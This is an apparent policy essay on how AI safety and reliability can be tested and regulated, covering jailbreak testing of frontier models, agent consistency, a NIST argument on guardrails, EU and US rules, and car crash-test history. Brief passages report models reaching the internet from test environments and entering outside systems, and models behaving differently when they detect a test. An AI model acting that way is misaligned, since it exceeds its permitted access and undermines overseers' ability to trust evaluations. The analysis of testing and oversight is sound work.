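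Results from 2026 are mixed. The Decoder reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for harmful cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The security vendor Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the July launch of the next model, GPT-5.6. Some took only hours, but the testers had much more access than ordinary users have.

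*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared four leading models under identical conditions in July. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing.

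GPT-5.6 withstood FAR.AI's attacks after the institute had broken it. A model's score depends heavily on what testers know, how long they have and which requests they try, so two scores are comparable only if the testers followed the same procedure. A model that withstands one set of attacks might still fail against a more determined attacker.

Even so, a buyer could use a common procedure to set a pass mark, requiring that FAR.AI's testers, or others who follow the same method, fail to break a model for less than a stated amount. Because two models have succeeded, the buyer could credibly threaten to refuse the others, much as Honda's engine made the same threat credible for exhaust limits. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that developers already use.

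Such a standard would raise the weakest models towards the best. To be technology-forcing, it would have to require a minimum attack cost higher than any current model achieves.

Thorough testing is expensive. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost more than $1 million, not counting the human testers. A large developer can afford this for a major release, but a small one might not be able to.

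The next model improved on at least one measure. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would still have an even chance of getting through within eight tries. These figures cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also uses software that looks for abuse and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts, so repeated attempts may get an attacker caught.

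### Forecasting an agent's failures

Most of an invoice agent's work involves no attacker, and the company mainly wants to know which invoices the agent will get wrong. To test whether an agent's errors can be predicted, Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on each task they used from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the rest.

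Past success on a task is a good basis for a forecast only if the agent is consistent. The researchers score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low across all 15 models, even though the researchers turned off, where they could, the setting that deliberately makes a model's answers random.

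This inconsistency can be easy to miss. If an agent has an 80% chance of handling a certain invoice correctly each time, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. A developer who shows only the best of five attempts will make the agent look almost perfect. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

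The researchers also asked each agent how confident it was after it finished a task. They measured discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5. Discrimination generally improved in newer models on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and it fell in some of the latest models. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that recognises its mistakes in one job will do so in another.

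These scores also come too late for some decisions. If an agent reports low confidence after preparing a payment, a clerk can stop the payment. But the company can't use that score to decide whether to give the agent the invoice, and the score doesn't help if the agent has already sent the money. A fuller test of predictability would require the forecast before the agent starts work.

Errors in a benchmark can distort its results. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, calibration especially improved, because correct answers that the answer key had marked wrong no longer made agents look overconfident. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the grader. A certifier would need to show that a pass does not depend on a favorable choice of tasks or grader.

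The number of tasks also limits what a test can show. Even a perfect record on 26 tasks would show only, with 95% confidence, that an agent fails on fewer than about 12% of similar tasks. To support a limit of one wrong payment in 1,000, the agent would have to process about 3,000 representative invoices without an error. A company that already has thousands of old invoices with known answers could run that test, but a similar test would be much harder for tasks that take hours or have no agreed answer. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which weakens the evidence further.

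### Has reliability risen as fast as capability?

Capability has risen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models completed fewer than 5% of its hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. But over the 24 months of releases that the Princeton group studied, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The study's newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it does not cover models released since the summer of 2026.

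Part of the gap comes from how the researchers define reliability. Their robustness score leaves out ordinary accuracy, so an agent that improves from processing 50 of 100 invoices correctly to 90 can keep the same score, even though most customers would call it more reliable. Many models were also close to the maximum score for coping with faulty tools, so they had little room to improve.

The evidence of a lag is stronger for consistency and for discrimination on GAIA, where the scores had plenty of room to rise. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be just as hard for the company to find. In the customer-service tests, recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

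### The NIST proof

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails, the rules and filters that block harmful requests, can prevent every jailbreak. The proof, published in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), adapts the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

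Vassilev models guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then has four steps:

1. An attacker can always lengthen a harmful prompt by adding harmless text, so there are infinitely many harmful prompts.
2. For any number *n*, there are only finitely many computer programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Some harmful prompt *x* must therefore have no program that short.
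3. Suppose the checker could verify, for some *x*, the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Someone could then write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs until it finds such an *x*, and outputs it.
4. That search program can be very short. It mainly has to store the number *n*, which takes only about 20 bits when *n* is a million. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits but outputs *x*, which contradicts the statement. So the checker can never verify it, although it is true for some prompts.

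Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any set of guardrails, but this does not follow from the four steps alone. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without computing that length. For example, a filter that accepts only 100 approved requests blocks every other prompt, including all those in the proof. Such a filter would make a chatbot almost useless, but the argument has no premise that the system must be useful.

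Real systems also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case. In one branch of its proof, short programs can produce every harmful prompt, which makes the statement about program length false. The checker fails to verify the statement because it is false, so this branch doesn't show a weakness in the guardrails.

Vassilev's informal argument about language is more persuasive. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Guardrails have to classify intent from the wording, and attackers can keep trying new wordings. The UK institute has broken every system it tested, which is empirical support for the same conclusion.

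NIST concludes that developers should replace one-time approval with continuous monitoring and updates. If undiscovered jailbreaks probably remain after any test, a certificate issued at launch shows only that the safeguards resisted the attacks people had tried by then. NIST recommends that expert teams keep looking for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails when a new attack is found, and that organisations limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. These recommendations are sensible even if the proof is weaker than NIST suggests.

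The aim is to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Someone who expects to steal $50,000 would spend $300 on a jailbreak, but not $100,000. Vassilev's theorem gives no failure rate and no method for finding the prompts that get through, so it does not rule out safeguards that achieve this.

OpenAI already repeats some tests. It checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then ran automated searches for new ones. An assessor would need continuing access to do the same, because even a well-intended update can leave a gap, and the UK institute could not confirm that the final fix for GPT-5.5 worked.

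### Where a pass mark is possible

A pass mark requires a measurable property, a repeatable test, and enough evidence to distinguish a real pass from a lucky one. Some properties of AI systems can already be tested this way, mostly when the task is narrow.

| Property | Best available evidence | Could a requirement set a pass mark now? |
|---|---|---|
| A small network obeys an exactly stated rule | Proof covering every input in a stated range | Yes |
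| An image classifier tolerates small changes to pixels | Proof for small networks; randomised smoothing for larger ones | Yes, but a high mark would reduce ordinary accuracy |
| An agent copes with new wording, changed formats and faulty tools | Repeated tests on a large, representative sample of tasks | Yes, for one defined job at a time |
| An agent gives the same result when it repeats a task | Several runs of each task under the same conditions | Yes, together with a minimum for accuracy |
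| An agent gives warning of its own mistakes | Comparison of stated confidence with results | Yes, for one defined job; a pass may not carry over to another |
| A model's safeguards resist skilled attackers | Time or money that experts need to break them under a fixed procedure | Yes, as a minimum cost of attack, with new tests after updates |
| A general-purpose language model never produces harmful output | No test or proof covers all possible prompts | No |
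| An agent almost never makes a catastrophic mistake | Proof of strict limits in the software around the model | Only for mistakes that those limits can prevent |

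## What do current AI rules and standards ask developers to show?

Several properties of AI systems can now be tested against a pass mark, but very few laws or standards set one. Most of the rules now in place in the European Union and the United States tend to favour a developer with a fragile system and excellent records over one with a robust system and sparse records, which encourages record-keeping more than research. One of the bills before the US Congress might be an exception.

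### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places detailed duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants or judging whether a person should get credit. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and toys. Article 15 requires all of them to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it up throughout their life. It adds some detail on each:

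- The developer must state the system's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use.
- The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, both its own and those of the people and software around it. Backup systems can help. If it keeps learning after sale, the developer must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data.
- The system must resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, the developer must guard against poisoned training data, tampered components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

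This is written as a performance requirement, but it contains no numbers, so the developer has to decide what level is appropriate. For most of the listed uses, the developer also carries out the conformity assessment itself. National authorities can later inspect a system, order it off the market and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An inspector can quickly spot a missing document, but showing that a system is not robust enough requires a test and a threshold, and the developer can dispute both. An inspection is therefore less risky for the developer of a fragile but well-documented system than for the developer of a robust but poorly documented one.

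Article 13 is more useful to developers of robust systems. It requires the instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer tested and that users can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could change them. This is close to a requirement for predictability, and buyers could use the figures to choose between systems.

The figures help buyers compare tools only if developers run the same test. Suppose two tools for sorting job applications each get 92% right on ordinary CVs. One developer tests its tool on scanned, translated and oddly formatted CVs and reports 88%. The other changes only the font and reports 91%, although its tool would have scored 70% on the harder test. An employer comparing the figures in the two instruction leaflets would buy the second tool, even though it is less reliable on varied CVs.

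### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

A common test could come from a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that a recognised body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe the process:

1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal provisions to cover and sets target dates.
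2. Experts draft the standard in a joint committee, JTC 21, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021.
3. An annex maps the standard's requirements to the legal provisions they support.
4. National standards bodies comment on the draft and vote.
5. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

According to the European Commission, a system that complies with a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the matching legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. A developer may use another method but must then justify it.

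Like certification credit in aviation, the presumption lets a developer know in advance what evidence an authority will accept. That certainty makes research more attractive if the standard sets a demanding result. If the standard mostly lists steps, only developers who follow them get that certainty. A developer with a better way of testing robustness would have to pay to defend it, while rivals using the standard's method would not.

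The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The quality management standard, EN 18286, has advanced furthest, and its draft went out for public comment in October 2025. It is a process standard, covering how a developer organises its work from design to monitoring after sale. The standards on risk management (prEN 18228), trustworthiness (prEN 18229) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282) are still drafts, as the prefix "pr" indicates. The second part of prEN 18229 covers accuracy and robustness, and will probably matter most to a developer with a more robust system.

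The Commission expected CEN and CENELEC to publish the first standards in 2026. It reviews the standards after publication, so publication alone does not bring the presumption of conformity. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like the one Suprema obtained, is not a substitute for these standards. The Commission considers ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions out of line with the Act's rules on quality management, so it asked for a new standard.

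### Why general standards leave pass marks to each sector

Even a finished standard on robustness may not set pass thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai of Sapienza University of Rome argue that a standard for AI in general cannot set meaningful thresholds, because the tolerable error depends on the use. A miss rate acceptable for moderating online posts would be too high for a tool that helps diagnose patients.

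AI is also usually one component of a larger system. A model that predicts machine breakdowns does little harm by itself. The danger depends on how operators interpret its warnings, whether false alarms lead them to ignore it, and how the maintenance schedule changes.

Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose two layers. A general standard would define the tests, such as how a system copes with unfamiliar data and whether its stated confidence matches its results. A profile for each sector would set the limits a system must meet. A profile for hospital triage might require a minimum sensitivity, the share of sick patients the system catches. A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories would not need new tools for every industry.

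The tests would have to allow for randomness, since the same model can give different answers to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai would call a result reproducible if the measured properties stay stable under controlled changes, even if individual outputs differ. A laboratory would fix the software versions and random settings for a baseline, then vary details such as prompt wording and report how much the scores changed. It would also report a confidence interval for safety metrics.

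Suppose a triage profile required 90% sensitivity, and the laboratory passed a system only if the whole 95% confidence interval was above that mark.

| Sick patients caught in the test | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 92 of 100 | 85% to 96% | Fail |
| 920 of 1,000 | 90.2% to 93.5% | Pass |
| 97 of 100 | 92% to 99% | Pass |

A developer whose system catches 92% of sick patients can pass, but needs a test about ten times as large as a developer whose system catches 97%. Under a rule like this, a better system is cheaper to certify, which gives developers a reason to improve their systems beyond the required level.

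The Commission's ten requests are all for general standards, so somebody still has to write the sector profiles. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a sector's authority and the digital technology authority may each assume that the other is responsible for a particular control. Without a profile, a general standard can make developers choose and justify a threshold, but a developer with a fragile system will choose a low one.

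### Who writes the standards, and when they apply

The choice of tests can decide which companies' systems pass, so it matters who sits on the standards committee. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration, that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards and that the public cannot find out who the experts work for.

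The European Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity and that it has no power to dictate technical content. It does send observers, with seven officials registered for JTC 21, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It can also refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, evidently wanted more, and her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records the request she made to the Commission on 27 November.

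None of this shows that companies have weakened the standard on robustness, but the history of car exhaust rules suggests why openness is useful. Engelhard could contradict the carmakers in 1972 because they made their case at public hearings. A firm with a better robustness test can do the same in Europe only if it can see what the committee is proposing.

The duties will also take effect late. They were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to regulated products in August 2027. Regulation 2026/1744 moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the standards were not ready. Developers who prepared a recruitment tool for the original date gained no legal advantage from doing so for 16 months, while those who waited could spend the money elsewhere.

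The EU's dates are still somewhat firmer than those of the American airbag rule. NHTSA could postpone its deadlines on its own, whereas the Commission needed the European Parliament and the member states to agree to a new law. But developers have now seen that a lack of standards can delay the duties, and some of them have staff on the committee that writes the standards.

### General-purpose models in the EU

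The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that other companies build products on. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and, if necessary, restrict or recall a model.

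A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Developers that sign it set their own limit on acceptable risk and promise not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

The required testing produces evidence that could support a pass mark, such as how long experts took to break a model's safeguards, but no provision sets a minimum time. A developer can comply whether its safeguards last four hours or 40, provided it can defend its own criteria.

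The quality of the evidence depends on the evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a plan by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to score evaluators on qualifications and independence. The AI Office presented the plan in July to experts from 19 organisations, who liked the idea but raised questions, including how to score financial independence. In the earlier certificate example, better evaluators would lower *q*, the chance that a fragile system passes. However, scoring evaluators would not settle how well a model has to perform.

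### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

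1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
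4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking follows several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

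That clause is the only part of the accord that describes how a model must behave, and the accord sets no test or limit for it. The auditor checks whether the controls work as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose one developer builds a monitor to catch 99% of a model's attempts to enter outside systems, and another builds one to catch 60%. If both monitors perform as designed, an auditor could give both companies the same favourable report.

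According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. The auditors will therefore start work before the standards they are supposed to apply exist, although they might help write them. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the news site Semafor, adds that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor.

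The accord sets no penalty for companies that break their promises. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start". The text mentions that Congress might later turn the measures into law. If it does, it would be worth rewording the auditor's task, because a legal duty to have working controls would still not specify how much they should catch.

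### A licence in practice

The federal government has more power over releases than the accord suggests. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) covers a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release. The government may have access to a model for up to 30 days, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

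The review soon looked less voluntary. Conner (2026) recounts in *The Many Open Questions* that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system.

Losing a flagship product for 19 days is a serious penalty, and it came quickly, so this system clearly has the credible enforcement that helped make exhaust limits work. It lacks the measurable target those limits also needed, because the administration had not published its framework by October, and outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or who had seen it.

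Research is less valuable when developers don't know what the buyer will test for. In the earlier example, a project was worth $15 million to a developer because it raised the chance of winning a $50 million contract from 40% to 70%. If the developer thinks there is only a 50% chance that the buyer will test for the relevant property, the project is worth $7.5 million. Firms that sell testing tools are even worse off, because they may never learn what the government looks for.

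Developers cannot train a model to pass a test they have not seen, which is one advantage of secrecy. But a government can publish the skills it will test and the score it requires while keeping the questions secret, as school examiners do.

Legal commentators disagree about what is wrong with the order. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that it creates a workable structure but fails to make it mandatory. A developer deciding what to research has reason to share both concerns, since officials with wide discretion could drop the review as easily as toughen it.

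### Three bills in Congress

A statute could specify the test in advance. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ mainly in the evidence they would require.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, could also require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a stated level of human oversight.

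Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the model, so it matters who chooses and pays them. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as a formal version of the administration's current approach, so its effect on research would depend on whether the regulator published clear criteria for approval.

The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers, but would set no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the July 2026 version's requirements: risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports, continuing assessments, and model cards (short documents about a model's abilities and limits). Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored that version, has since put forward a revised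 bill. Apart from the power to block dangerous models, the listed requirements would pose little difficulty for a developer with good documentation and an ordinary model.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to rewarding developers for robustness. Government testers would examine the model itself, and good documentation could not make up for a failed test. But the draft leaves the standards to be set later, and they could be as vague as the EU's "appropriate level". However the standards are worded, the draft would also make developers pay when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Such liability could make robustness worth its cost in the earlier example, where developers did not invest because part of the benefit went to outsiders.

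Most of the draft act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and was reporting test results for GPT-6 Astra by September. At that pace, the act's first standards would have to work for models several generations newer than those its drafters have seen.

### State laws

California is one of the states that have already acted. The main duties in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their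 risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

The law sets no required level of safety, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A developer that promises its safeguards will withstand 40 hours of expert attack breaks the law if they last only 30, while one that promises only "appropriate testing" does not, even if its safeguards fail in ten minutes. This gives developers a reason to promise less. But the frameworks are published, so customers and journalists can compare these promises, and a company may lose business if its framework is visibly weaker than its competitors'.

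Texas's AI law, which also took effect in January 2026, mainly bans certain intentional misuses of AI. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while following a recognised framework for managing AI risk. This gives companies a small incentive to look for faults, but only the narrow kind that the law covers. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027.

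Congress could still override state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would have done so for three years, but none of the three current proposals would displace stronger state laws. OpenAI has suggested writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, which Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism". If the federal version copied California's law, it would extend disclosure duties nationwide without requiring developers to achieve any particular result.

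### The rules compared

| Rule | Process or performance? | Who checks? | What happens on failure? | Does a more robust system fare better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Performance in form, without pass marks, plus many process duties | Usually the developer; national authorities later | Fines; removal from the market | Slightly, through the figures in the instructions |
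| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Mostly process, with compulsory adversarial testing | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | Fines; restriction or recall | Only against the developer's own criteria |
| White House accord | Process | An internal team, an outside auditor and the board | No penalty | Hardly |
| June 2026 executive order | Unclear while the framework is secret | The federal government | Delay or withdrawal, through export controls | Possibly, but outsiders cannot tell how |
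| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Performance, if the government sets measurable standards | Government evaluators inside companies | The government can block release; the developer is liable for harm to others | Yes, especially through liability |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Depends on the criteria for approval | Independent verification organisations | No approval, so no release | Yes, if the criteria are clear |
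| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Mostly process | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models | Only if the model might otherwise count as dangerous |
| California's frontier AI law | Process, mainly disclosure | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Hardly, and ambitious promises add legal risk |

Almost none of these rules cover the invoice agent. Paying suppliers is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 does not apply. The rules for general-purpose models may cover the model behind the agent, but they concern disasters such as biological attacks and large-scale hacking. An agent that sends $2,000 to the wrong account every week could comply with every rule in the table. A finance director who wants fewer than one wrong payment in 1,000 will have to write that limit into the contract.

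## Do ratings, certificates and insurance make buyers pay for safety?

No law limits an invoice agent's mistakes, so the pressure to reduce them has to come from customers, certifiers and insurers. In the 2010s, a crash test that insurers fund led carmakers to redesign nearly a hundred models, although no law required it. Carmakers had long argued that such pressure was weak because customers would not pay for safety.

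### Ford's safety campaign of 1956

Ford fitted its 1956 models with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly in a crash, and sold seat belts and a padded dashboard as extras. It set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety. In January 1956, after Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales, Ford's managers told their publicists to play down safety, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a catalogue entry from The Henry Ford museum.

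The sales figures don't support that conclusion. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% that year, but the industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. Chevrolet had restyled its cars, while Ford had hardly changed its own. Ford reported that 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, more than its suppliers could deliver.

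Six in seven buyers declined the seat belts, and nobody knows how many cars Ford would have sold without the campaign, so Ronan's conclusion that safety did sell is also too strong.

Buyers had no easy way to judge a seat belt. In 1956 the testing organisation Consumers Union tried 39 brands, and 26 fell short of minimum performance standards. The failures included belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options. The carmakers' trade association had opposed a proposal for the American Standards Association to write a common standard, so a company that made a better belt had little way to prove it to buyers.

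### A crash test that insurers fund

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by American car insurers, has published comparable crash ratings since 1995. In its first test, 40% of a car's front end hit a barrier. Nearly every model eventually did well, but people still died in frontal crashes. IIHS studied such crashes in cars with good ratings and found that nearly a quarter of those with serious or fatal injuries were small overlap crashes, in which only a front corner hits something, such as a tree. The impact can miss the main beams meant to absorb its energy.

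IIHS introduced a small overlap test in 2012. A car traveling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid, 5-foot-tall barrier with only 25% of its front end, on the driver's side. Engineers measure how far the structure pushes into the cabin, use a dummy to estimate the driver's injuries, and judge how well the belt and airbags control the dummy's movement. The car then gets a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

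Claims Journal (2012) listed the first results, for 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. Only the Acura TL and the Volvo S60 were rated good, and the Infiniti G was rated acceptable. Four cars were rated marginal. Four models from Mercedes-Benz, Audi and Lexus were rated poor, so a high price evidently did not guarantee protection in this kind of crash.

IIHS then checked whether the results affected sales. For her *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012), interviewers telephoned Volvo's American dealers within a few weeks of the announcement. Sales of the S60 were 41% higher in the week after the announcement than in the week before, and sales of all Volvos were 18% higher. The 156 dealers who gave figures for four weeks reported these sales:

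| Week in 2012 | Volvo S60 | Other Volvos |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July–4 August | 317 | 729 |
| 5–11 August | 261 | 537 |
| 12–18 August (results on the 14th) | 329 | 493 |
| 19–25 August | 369 | 575 |

The week before the announcement was slow, which makes the increase look larger. Compared with the average of the two earlier weeks, S60 sales in the last week were up 28%, but sales of other Volvos were down 9%, so some customers may have chosen the S60 over another Volvo. The survey had no figures for other makes. It is reasonable evidence that a good rating attracted buyers to one model for a short time, but not that the rating won Volvo many new customers.

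Carmakers still responded. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models by mid-2016, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. Most strengthened the frame around the occupants, sometimes with a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal. Some extended the bumper, and many lengthened the side airbags. About 10% of the first models tested were rated good and 40% poor, but by 2023 virtually every model was rated good.

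### Stronger on one side

The test covered only the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver but many have no passenger. In 2016 IIHS repeated the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good ratings.

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
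| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. The two sides of the RAV4 and the Rogue were visibly different under the bumper covers. The Forester looked the same on both sides but still protected the passenger less well than the driver, so an inspector could not have found the weakness without a crash test.

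The carmakers were not entirely to blame, since IIHS had encouraged them to deal with the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. When IIHS repeated its older 40% test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, both did well. IIHS attributes this to tests in countries where people drive on the left, which hit the right-hand side of the car, so a model sold worldwide has to be strong on both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had no similar reason to protect both sides equally in that kind of crash.

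IIHS launched a passenger-side rating in October 2017 and made an acceptable or good result a condition of its top award for 2018. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that none of the first 13 cars had a poor or marginal structure. These were different cars from the SUVs, so the comparison is rough, but many had new passenger airbags that appeared to be designed for the test. Mays had earlier reported for Cars.com that IIHS was also considering picking the side at random, as it did in its roof-strength test, where carmakers had to reinforce both sides.

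### Fewer deaths

A crash test rating is useful only if it predicts what happens on the road. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* compared drivers in frontal crashes, allowing for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 11% for vehicles rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, although the 5% could have been due to chance.

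IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) covers all frontal crashes because American crash records don't identify small overlap crashes. It therefore suggests that the benefit is larger in the crashes that the test imitates. But going from acceptable to good made almost no measurable difference to deaths, even though carmakers worked hard for the higher rating.

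IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements carmakers made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The calculation compares actual deaths with the number expected if the share of cars with good ratings had never risen. The estimate therefore includes the effect of any improvements carmakers would have made without the tests. Insurers gave IIHS $600 million over the period, or about $23 million a year, so the programme would have been cheap even if the true number of lives saved were a tenth as large.

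### Is there a crash test for AI?

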